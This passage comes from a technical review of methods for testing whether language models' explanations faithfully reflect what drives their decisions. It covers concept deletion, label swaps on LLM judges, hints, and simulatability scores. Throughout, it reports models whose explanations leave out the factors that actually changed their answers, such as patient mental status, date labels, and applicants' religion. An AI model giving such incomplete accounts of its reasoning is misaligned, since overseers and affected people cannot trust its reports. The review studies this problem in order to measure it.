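$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \sum_{y} p_v(y)\,\ln\frac{p_v(y)}{p(y)}$$

where $V$ is the set of changes made to the concept, $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to the original question, and $p_v(y)$ is its probability after change $v$. The inner sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If removing a concept changes a model's answers from 80% A and 20% B to 40% A and 60% B, the effect is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or 0.38.

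This figure is not a probability and has no upper limit. It also depends on the starting probabilities. With two possible answers, a fall in one answer's probability from 99% to 89% gives an effect of 0.17, while a fall from 55% to 45% gives 0.02. Effects are therefore easier to compare within one question than between questions. Effects can't be negative, so chance inflates them, as it does absolute differences. With two possible answers, two sets of 50 responses to the same question would have an average divergence of about 0.02.

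A concept's *explanation-implied effect* is the share of the model's explanations that present it as a reason. Matton and colleagues define the faithfulness of a model's explanations of a question as the correlation between the causal effects and the implied effects of the question's concepts. A score near 1 means the model cites concepts in proportion to their causal effects, and a negative score means it tends to cite concepts with weaker effects more often.

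The score for a dataset is the average of the scores for its questions. A single correlation over every concept in the dataset could be high even if the explanations put the concepts in the wrong order within each question, because some questions may have larger effects and more citations across all their concepts.

### Sharing information between questions

Fifty answers leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model gives its favourite answer about 80% of the time, the estimated change in log-odds after a rewrite has a standard error of about 0.5. Matton and colleagues reduce this uncertainty with a *Bayesian hierarchical model*, which estimates the effects in all the questions together. It assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, although the direction can differ between questions. Formally, each change in log-odds $\beta$ in category $K$ comes from a normal distribution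 with a mean of zero,

$$\beta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_K^2)$$

and the data determine $\sigma_K$, the typical size of an effect in that category.

For a rough calculation, suppose a tester has measured one concept about identity and one about context in each of four questions, with a standard error of 0.5 for every measurement.

| Category | Raw changes in log-odds | Weight on the raw figure | A raw change of 1.0 becomes |
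|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.5, −1.1, 1.0, −0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Context | 1.0, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The average squared change for identity is 1.275. Noise accounts for 0.5², or 0.25, of this. The remaining 1.025 comes from real effects and makes up 80% of the total, so the tester keeps 80% of each raw change. For the context category, the average squared change is 0.2725, almost all of which could be noise, so the tester keeps only 8%. The two raw changes of 1.0 lead to very different estimates because large changes are common in one category and rare in the other. Identity still counts as influential even though its changes nearly cancel out when averaged, because the calculation squares them first.

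This pooling improves most estimates but can shrink a real effect that is unusual for its category, so the choice of categories matters. For one dataset, GPT-4o first sorted the concepts into 40 categories. Most were too small for pooling to help much, so the researchers merged the 40 into three.

A second hierarchical model does the same for the faithfulness scores. A question often has fewer than ten concepts, which makes its correlation unreliable, so the model pulls it towards the dataset average. Suppose the average is 0.3 and one question has a raw score of −0.4 with a standard error of 0.5. The model assumes that true scores vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1, so the question's raw score gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The pooled score is 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0.3, or −0.26. The same fit gives the tester an estimate for each question and one for the whole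 dataset.

### Scores for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

One dataset contained 30 questions about pairs of people, most of them deliberately ambiguous, adapted from a social bias benchmark. The other contained 30 patient descriptions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. The table gives the faithfulness scores with 90% intervals.

| Model | Questions about people | Medical questions |
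|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

All three models are more than two years old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The oldest model scored highest on both datasets, but the intervals overlap widely. Their width comes mostly from the assumption that the correlations have a standard deviation of 1. With 30 questions, that assumption would make a 90% interval extend about 0.3 either side of the average even if the researchers had measured every question perfectly. Correlations can't have a standard deviation larger than 1, so the intervals are probably too wide. Comparing the models directly on the same questions would be a better test of the ranking.

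In one question, a rich man checked the oven for a bake sale while a low-income man asked for help with measurements, and the models had to choose which man was generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered "undetermined", and the GPT models gave ambiguous evidence as their reason. But when Matton and colleagues removed the descriptions of the men's wealth, which made the question no less ambiguous, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.64, but always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training that discourages answers about social groups.

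GPT-3.5 was also more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help when the question described him as rich. It still had the highest faithfulness score of the three models on this question, 0.72, because the tasks had a large effect on its answers and its explanations cited them. A model can therefore score well even when its explanations omit something that a bank or employer would consider a serious omission.

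The score can also be high when no concept has much effect. In a question about which of two office workers was productive, every concept had an effect of 0.02 or 0.03 on Claude's answers, about what chance would produce. Claude's explanations scored 0.82 because they always cited the workers' activities, which happened to have a slightly larger effect. Testers should therefore publish the effects alongside the correlation.

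Five of the questions had clear answers in the text, such as which person had stayed in the car. All three models scored 0.95 on these, which is some evidence that the method can detect faithful explanations where they are likely.

### The patient's mental status

In one of the medical questions, the models had to choose the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. The table shows each concept's effect on Claude's answers and how often Claude's explanations cited it.

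| Concept | Causal effect | Cited |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival (alert and oriented) | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Age | 0.09 | 0% |
| Vital signs (low blood pressure and pulse) | 0.07 | 100% |
| Belief that she is overweight | 0.07 | 100% |
| Collapse at practice | 0.05 | 84% |
| Fluid given by the ambulance crew | 0.05 | 0% |
| Eating disorder | 0.04 | 100% |
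| Gender | 0.03 | 0% |

Removing the words "alert and oriented" changed Claude's usual answer from cognitive-behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric care. The change may be medically sensible, since an alert patient is less likely to need in-patient care. But a doctor who read the explanations would conclude that mental status played no part and that vital signs were important.

The faithfulness score for this question was −0.27, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.22. It depends heavily on the mental status row. Removing that row would change the ordinary correlation between the two columns from −0.33 to 0.21.

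The small effect of the eating disorder is probably misleading. A model can infer anorexia from the patient's refusal of meals and her belief that she is overweight, so deleting the diagnosis removes little information. Matton and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. Because of it, frequent citation of a concept with a small effect is weak evidence of unfaithfulness. The omission of mental status, which has a large effect, is stronger evidence, because overlap can hide an effect but is unlikely to create a large one.

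GPT-4o's explanations cited mental status only 10% of the time, which the researchers describe as a milder case of the same pattern. But none of the nine concepts had an effect above 0.04 on GPT-4o's answers, so the order of the effects is mostly noise.

A larger omission occurred in a question about which drug had caused a confused man's condition. His apartment had been cold overnight, and this detail had an effect of 1.32 on Claude's answers, but only 16% of Claude's explanations cited it. The explanations always cited the physical examination, which had an effect of 0.05. The researchers picked these questions to illustrate unfaithfulness, and in another question from the same dataset both GPT models scored 0.85 or more.

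### A simpler test on newer models

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 MedQA questions, including newer models such as GLM-4.7-Flash and MiniMax-M2.5. Each model cited up to five concepts behind each answer. The researchers then deleted the cited concepts from the question one at a time and asked it again after each deletion. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The share ranged from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to about a third for a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

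This doesn't replicate the earlier study, because it doesn't measure the effects of concepts that the models left out. The 23.3% is also hard to interpret. Exam questions usually give several clues to the same diagnosis, so many answers probably don't depend on any single clue. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) raises the same objection to *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which blanked out one step of a model's medical reasoning at a time.

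Noise, by contrast, can make the measured effect of a deletion too large. When Bolla and colleagues asked the same questions ten times, one model, OpenBioLLM-8B, gave its usual answer 73% of the time. If its replies varied between two answers, two replies to an unchanged question would differ 27% to 39% of the time, depending on how evenly the variation is spread over questions. Deletions changed 28% of its answers, so noise could account for all of these changes if both tests used the same temperature.

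Noise could also explain why deletions in the study changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of correct ones. Models are usually less consistent on questions that are hard for them, so their wrong answers would change more often than their correct ones even without deletions. Bolla and colleagues instead suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

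### Labels on the texts that models judge

Two studies avoided most of these difficulties by adding their own concept to the texts being judged. Developers often use language models to judge which of two texts is better. A researcher can attach a label to each text, such as "written in 1950", and then swap the labels. The researcher doesn't have to extract a concept, the swap changes nothing else in the texts, and checking whether an explanation mentions the label is fairly easy.

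*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5 and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The table shows the shift, which is how many percentage points more often a judge chose the first text when it had the favoured label than when the other text had it.

| Favoured label | GPT-4o, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, ELI5 | Gemini, LitBench |
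|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, not 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human, not unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human, not language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Language model, not unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

No explanation mentioned a label in any of these tests, but several of the shifts are too small to interpret. With 100 pairs, a shift of less than 6 points can't be statistically significant on McNemar's test, even if every changed verdict went the same way. The researchers describe a consistent ranking of human, language model and unknown source, but Gemini's results on LitBench fit it poorly. If Gemini ranked unknown sources last, "human" should have had a bigger advantage over "unknown" than over "language model", but its advantage over "unknown" was much smaller.

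*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested six judges and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. Most of the judge models were already old. The table shows the LitBench results for three kinds of label, giving the shift in points and then the share of explanations that mentioned the label.

| Judge | Date | Human or language model | Education |
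|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0% | 16 / 0% | 8 / 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1% | 7 / 0% | 19 / 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0% | 45 / 1.5% | 35 / 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5% | 25 / 0% | 74 / 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0% | 25 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0% | 11 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% |

On ELI5, Gemma and Qwen mentioned labels much more often. Date labels shifted Gemma's verdicts by 37 points and Qwen's by 32, and their explanations mentioned the date 46% and 57% of the time. GPT-4o's and Llama's verdicts shifted by 30 and 37 points, but their explanations never mentioned the date. Source labels had much less influence on ELI5 than on LitBench. They shifted the verdicts of GPT-4o, Qwen and Llama by only 6 or 7 points, and no judge mentioned them more than 2% of the time. GPT-4o's date shifts are identical in the two studies, so the second may have reused results from the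 first.

Gender and ethnicity labels had little effect on verdicts in either dataset. Gender labels shifted verdicts by −6 to 4 points, and no explanation mentioned gender. Ethnicity labels shifted Gemma's ELI5 verdicts by 0 points and Qwen's by 3, but 25% of Gemma's explanations and 46% of Qwen's mentioned ethnicity. These are net shifts, so changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Even so, the results suggest that a model can often mention a feature that has little influence on its decisions.

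A judge could reasonably shift its decisions in response to these labels, since a 1950 explanation of a scientific question could well be out of date and an expert's answer is more likely to be right. But someone reading the judge's explanations would not know that it had used the labels.

### Whether an omission is unfaithful

An explanation can't include everything that influenced a decision, and the judges' prompt asked for "a brief explanation". A loan officer who gives two reasons for a refusal isn't deceiving anyone by leaving out a third that hardly mattered. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers often mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones.

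One study tested three small models on multiple-choice questions, adding hints such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. But the reasoning still affected the answer in many of those cases. In many settings, replacing it with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%. A hint can affect an answer by changing which arguments a model writes down, even if the model never mentions the hint.

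Zaman and Srivastava then sampled many explanations for each question. If a model leaves out the hint only to be brief, some of the explanations should include it. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the two Llama models. When the hint was hidden in the prompt's formatting or in the pattern of example answers, sampling more explanations barely changed that chance. They conclude that many omissions of the professor hint are consistent with incompleteness, but that the other hints show a different pattern.

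The 90% figure could arise even if most explanations left out the hint. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 explanations would do so 89% of the time. So the model can mention the professor, but someone who reads only one explanation may have about a one in eight chance of seeing that mention.

An explanation can reasonably omit a feature for brevity if that feature mattered less than the ones it includes. Brevity doesn't account for the omission of mental status from Claude's explanations of the anorexia question, because they included vital signs and four other concepts with smaller effects. A test of a single hint could not show this, because it doesn't compare effects and citations across all the concepts in a case.

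### What many explanations can show

Brevity is also a less plausible reason for leaving out a feature when many explanations omit it. Suppose a candid model has so little space that it leaves out the deciding feature half the time. The chance that 20 independent explanations would all omit it is about one in a million. For Claude 3 Haiku on LitBench, swapping the dates shifted the verdicts by 71 points, so it must have changed the verdict in at least 71 of the 100 pairs. Each pair has two explanations, one for each order of the dates, and if the swap changed the verdict, the dates were decisive both times. Claude 3 Haiku mentioned the date in none of those 142 explanations, though a candid judge should have mentioned it in many of them.

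In Gemma's ELI5 results, by contrast, the dates changed the verdict in at least 37% of pairs, and 46% of the explanations mentioned the dates. These totals are consistent with honest explanations, but they don't show that the mentions occurred in the cases where the dates changed the verdict.

If Claude repeatedly leaves a factor that affects its decisions out of its explanations, the omission isn't random, but it could still follow a convention. Claude may have learned from medical writing to mention abnormal findings and leave out normal ones, such as a patient being alert. It would then be omitting the reason without intending to hide it, but its explanations would be just as misleading to a doctor who relied on them.

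*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to hiring, loans and university admissions with seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. A language model first suggested concepts that might affect the decisions. The researchers then compared two versions of each case, one with more of the concept and one with less, using between 766 and 2,500 cases per concept. They looked for citations only in cases where the decision differed between the two versions, because the reasoning need not mention a concept that made no difference. They counted a concept as an unstated influence if it had a statistically significant effect and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of those cases.

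They found such influences in all three tasks, usually between 2 and 6 percentage points. In hiring, gender had an unstated influence in favour of women in five of the seven models. In loans, both Gemma models approved more applications that showed fluent English or a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. In its reasoning on one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and an acceptable risk in the other.

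Claude's reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Some of these decisions would have changed by chance, since each version got only one answer, so even a model that fully reported religion's influence would not cite it every time. The reported effect and p-value imply that roughly 350 of the 2,500 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If chance changes are equally likely in either direction, they could account for about 260 of the 350, leaving about 90 due to religion. A model that fully reported religion's influence might then cite it in only a quarter of the changed decisions. Claude's rate is about half of that, which suggests substantial under-reporting, but much less than a comparison with 100% would suggest.

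These citation rates also depend on how accurately GPT-5-mini, which read the explanations in the study, identified citations. Two of the researchers labelled 100 examples, with a kappa of 0.74 between them. GPT-5-mini agreed with their consensus on 84% of examples, with a kappa of 0.67. It tended to find citations where the researchers found none, so the true rate may be lower than 12.4%.

Mentions that don't affect the decision are a harder problem. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote about applicants' backgrounds, sometimes adding that they were "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count a dismissal like this as a citation, while Matton and colleagues would not. If dismissals count as citations, a model that always mentions race and then denies using it would never be counted as having an unstated racial bias, however much race affected its decisions. A tester should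 therefore record citations and dismissals separately.

A bank can check whether mentions of postcode are informative by changing the postcode several times in each of a large set of applications. It can then compare how often the original explanations mention postcode when the changes affect the decision and when they don't. If the rates are 40% and 5%, the explanations omit postcode in most cases where it mattered, but a mention is still a useful warning that it did. If both rates are 20%, a mention is no help in judging whether postcode affected that applicant's decision.

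## Testing whether explanations predict the model's other decisions

If the explanation "refused because the applicant has had this job for only four months" describes a loan model's policy, the model should be more willing to approve a similar applicant with ten years in the job. Researchers can test an explanation by checking predictions like this, without matching each phrase to a measured effect. An explanation is informative about a policy if an observer who reads it predicts the model's decisions on related cases better than an observer who doesn't. Researchers call this property *simulatability*, because the observer tries to simulate the model.

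### The procedure

1. The model decides an original case and explains its decision.
2. The tester chooses related cases that differ from the original in a few respects.
3. An observer, either a person or another language model, sees the original case, the decision and a related case, and predicts what the model will decide in the related case.
4. The observer predicts again, this time with the explanation as well.
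5. The model decides the related cases, and the tester counts the correct predictions with and without the explanation.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as

$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x') \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x')$$

where $P$ is the observer, $x$ the original case, $y$ the decision, $x'$ the related case and $e$ the explanation. The decision appears in both because it is informative by itself. Anyone who knows that the model refused one applicant will expect it to refuse a nearly identical one, and the explanation shouldn't get credit for that.

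### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, score explanations by their *normalised simulatability gain*, or NSG:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}$ and $\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$ are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. Suppose observers predict 70% of a loan model's decisions without explanations and 79% with them. The explanations added 9 of the 30 points needed for perfect prediction, so they score 9/30, or 30%. An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged scores 0%, and one that lowers it from 70% to 67% scores −10%.

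Because the score is the share of the remaining gap that is closed, a rise from 90% to 93% also counts as 30%. The score becomes unstable when observers are already nearly perfect. A rise from 98% to 99% scores 50%, although it depends on one case in a hundred.

### Earlier tests

Researchers had already tested explanations of simpler models for simulatability, which is how well people can use an explanation to predict a model's answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this test to explanations in ordinary prose. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain their answers to factual yes-or-no questions, and asked people what each explanation implied about related questions. When people could infer an answer, it matched the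 model's actual answer 77% to 84% of the time.

The study had no condition without explanations, so it can't show how many of those answers people would have guessed anyway. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation (0.02) with how accurately it predicted the model's other answers, so plausibility is poor evidence that an explanation is informative.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison with predictions made without explanations. Explanations helped both people and language models predict answers to the same kind of question. The average gain was about 31 percentage points for a weaker observer model and 15 for a stronger one. The gain also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. When they added background facts to a question, the stronger observer was right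 62.7% of the time without an explanation, which left less room for improvement. The corresponding figure for the weaker observer was 40.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because observers could decline to answer. Some of the weaker observer's large gain may come from answering more often.

### Eighteen models and seven datasets

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models that were current in January 2026, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used seven datasets, each with 1,000 pairs of an original and a related case. In six, the models made a prediction about a person: heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, job resignation, income, or whether a bank customer would open a deposit account. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

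For the six prediction tasks, the researchers sorted numerical features into bands and took related cases from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. This avoids implausible combinations, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. They also mixed the true outcomes among the related cases. Five language models served as observers, and the table averages the observers' results for seven of the 18 models. The last column gives the share of pairs in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

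| Model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

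Explanations helped for every model, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The smallest models scored lowest, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently score higher. Average NSG varied more between datasets, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so its explanations made the observers considerably worse at predicting its decisions.

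No observer could have reached 100%, because the models' answers vary. Mayne and colleagues asked the models the same questions repeatedly and estimated that the highest possible NSG was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Qwen's explanations therefore closed about 46% of the gap that an observer could have closed, and Gemma's about 38%, although the two models' NSG scores were nearly equal.

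Explanations also helped stronger observers less. The two strongest, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, correctly predicted 78% to 79% of decisions without explanations, about as many as the other three predicted with explanations. Explanations closed about 23% of the remaining gap for the two strongest and 33% to 36% for the others. If people behave like these observers, a bank whose staff know the loan model well should expect gains closer to 23%.

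### Changed and unchanged decisions

When the model gave the same answer to both cases, the five observers wrongly predicted a different answer 17% to 39% of the time without explanations, and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations correct observers' errors. But an explanation that confidently defends the original answer might make observers more likely to predict that answer again, whether or not the explanation describes the model's policy.

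The published figures also imply that explanations helped less when the model's answer changed. For the observer gpt-oss-20b, explanations raised accuracy by 17.2 points where the answer stayed the same, but by 10.9 points overall. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two groups, so the gain on changed answers must be below 10.9 points. If more than 63% of answers stayed the same, explanations made this observer less accurate on the changed answers. For the other four observers, that threshold is between 65% and 89%.

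An applicant who asks what would have led to an approval is asking about cases where the decision changes. A tester should therefore report scores for changed and unchanged decisions separately, along with the score for always predicting no change. If a model keeps its answer in 80% of related cases, that prediction is right 80% of the time, about as often as the observers were with explanations.

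### Explanations written by other models

To find out whether any reasonable explanation would help, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model that belonged to a different family but had given the same answer to the original case. They used the three best models in each family.

| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
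| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon resign. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had joined less than three years ago, while Sonnet's emphasised her low salary and junior position for someone of her age and education. In the related case, the employee had been there longer and had a higher degree. Only GPT-5.2 changed its answer. All five observers predicted both models' answers correctly from each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

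On average, though, the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on anything that only the model could report. It could come from general knowledge of the task, policies the models share, or the encouragement to repeat the original answer.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to privileged knowledge that a model has of itself. A simpler possibility is that a model's decisions and explanations both draw on the same beliefs about the task. If one model treats length of service as the best predictor of resignation, that belief will affect both its decisions and its explanations, even if the model can't observe how it decides.

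In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They found no sign of privileged knowledge, since each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same examples. The experiment tested trained predictions instead of ordinary explanations, so the result doesn't contradict the small advantage in the table, but it makes the simpler account more plausible.

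### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of pairs for the ten models they compared. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue ahead and kill the four men inside it instead of swerving into four women. It explained that a car should generally keep its course. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, and Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

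The rate probably overstates how often explanations cause errors, because it counts a pair even if every observer was also wrong without the explanation. Some errors also occur because models answer inconsistently. The limits on NSG imply that about 6% of Qwen 3 32B's answers and 3% of Gemma 3 27B's differed from the model's usual answer. Gemma's inconsistent answers could account for less than half of the 6.2% of pairs in which every observer was wrong. To isolate the harm done by explanations, a tester would count the pairs in which observers were right before reading the explanation and wrong afterwards.

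### What the test adds to a comparison of weights

The observer uses the whole explanation, so nobody has to label the features it cites. For example, a list of the two groups' ages, genders and occupations would not include GPT-5.2's principle about keeping the car on course. The tester still needs a way to construct related cases, and Mayne and colleagues used the features in their datasets to do this.

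Explanations can also contain conditional rules. Suppose a loan model ignores savings for salaried applicants but requires £10,000 in savings from self-employed ones. A regression would recover this interaction only if the tester thought to include it. An explanation that states the rule helps an observer predict decisions about both groups, so it gets a higher score.

The test also works for tasks without a fixed set of answers, though less precisely. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes news summaries and explains that a summary should include the key event. From that explanation, an observer can predict that the model's summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but not how the summary will be worded.

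### When observers can guess the policy

An observer who already knows how most models judge credit risk may predict a loan model's decisions without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the observers were language models. They predicted the output of small text classifiers on test sets where the classifier was right about half the time, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score about 50%. On several datasets, one observer scored above 70% after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the classes, so it must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

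Adding explanations (lists of influential words, concepts or short rationales) changed the predictions little. The clearest gains came on a hard task, telling apart emotions such as anger and annoyance. A small gain can mean that an explanation contains little information or that the observer didn't use it, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Hiding the class names behind codes prevented this kind of guessing, but the best "explanation" was then one that revealed which class each code stood for and contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an empty explanation as a control, using several observers, and selecting more cases in which the model makes mistakes. For a bank, the equivalent of selecting those cases would be to select more applications on which its loan model departs from ordinary lending practice.

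Karvonen and colleagues looked for behaviour that is hard to guess. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained models to explain such behaviour. The explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of other edits, but misled strong observers because they contained specific claims that were often wrong. Good results on familiar tasks may therefore not carry over to the surprising decisions that people most want explained.

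### Choosing how far the related cases should differ

If the related cases are almost identical to the original, the model will rarely change its answer, and observers can do well by predicting no change. If they differ too much, the explanation may no longer apply. Mayne and colleagues cite a case from the 2023 study in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea after comparing their weights. To predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer also has to know the weight the model would give for a dollar bill. In their data, the NSG for Qwen 3 32B fell as they raised the maximum number of differing features from one to three to five, so scores are not comparable between tests that use different distances between the original and related cases.

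### How explanations can be informative and incomplete

The judge studies and the medical example showed that explanations often omit influential facts, while Mayne and colleagues found that explanations help observers predict the model's decisions. Both can be true of the same explanations. Suppose a tester has 1,000 related loan applications, and observers predict 700 decisions correctly without explanations. The postcode differs from the original in 100 of the applications and changes the decision in 20 of those. If the explanations describe the model's policy perfectly except that they never mention postcode, observers will get those 20 wrong and the other 980 right. The explanations therefore correct 280 of the 300 wrong predictions, an NSG of 93%. A tester checking for completeness would examine the 20 decisions that the postcode changed and find that none of the explanations mentioned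 it.

The first figure measures the information gained over all the related cases, and the second measures whether a particular influence is missing from the explanations. Zaman and Srivastava make the same distinction, noting that an explanation can let an observer reproduce a model's answer while leaving out a cue in the prompt. If the postcode had been the same in every pair, the NSG would have been 100% and the omission would have gone undetected.

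Real omissions can be just as hard to detect. The unstated influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found usually had effects of 2 to 6 percentage points. If a dataset has eleven features and the two members of each pair differ in at most two of them, each feature differs in at most about 18% of pairs on average. Mentioning a 4-point influence would then improve prediction in fewer than 1% of pairs, while observers with explanations still got 18% to 30% wrong for other reasons.

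This arithmetic also weakens one of Mayne and colleagues' conclusions. In the income data, highly misleading explanations were about equally common whether or not race, sex or age differed between the cases. They take this as a sign that models don't systematically hide their use of these features. But if race changes few decisions, leaving it out of the explanations will mislead few observers. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a White woman who had never married and a low income for a Black divorced woman with the same executive job. Its explanation for the first prediction cited mainly the job and mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both features changed at once and Sonnet answered each case only once, so we can't tell from this pair which feature mattered, or whether the difference was noise.

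The contrast is also partly due to differences in the test material. Some of the unfavourable results come from tests that plant hints in the prompt, which newer models often ignore. In a LessWrong summary of their study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Anthropic stopped using such a test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this reason. Other unfavourable results come from questions about social groups, where the two methods agree better. When Mayne and colleagues applied their test to the social bias benchmark that Matton and colleagues had used, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for each in the main test. They had a language model write the related cases for this benchmark, which could account for some of the drop.

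A longer explanation may omit less but be harder to use. For the Qwen 3 models, reasoning traces averaging 722 words helped observers less than explanations averaging 135 words. An organisation that wants explanations to be both informative and complete should therefore test for each. A bank concerned about postcode can add pairs that differ only in postcode and score them separately. If the explanations never mention postcode, observers will predict no change in these pairs and will be wrong whenever the postcode changes the decision.

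## Testing the methods on models whose weights are known

When a model's explanations disagree with a regression on its decisions, either could be wrong. To test both, researchers can train a model to follow weights they chose, then check how closely the regression and the model's reports match those weights.

### One hundred invented decision makers

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried a simple version of this in *Tell Me About Yourself*. They *fine-tuned* language models (trained them further on new examples) to make risky or cautious economic decisions. The models could describe this tendency when asked, even though the examples never described it.

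Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, extended the method to numerical weights. They invented 100 decision makers, each of whom chose between two options of one kind. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each domain differed on five attributes, and the researchers drew a weight for each attribute at random between −100 and 100. The decision maker always chose the option $o$ with the higher score

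$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

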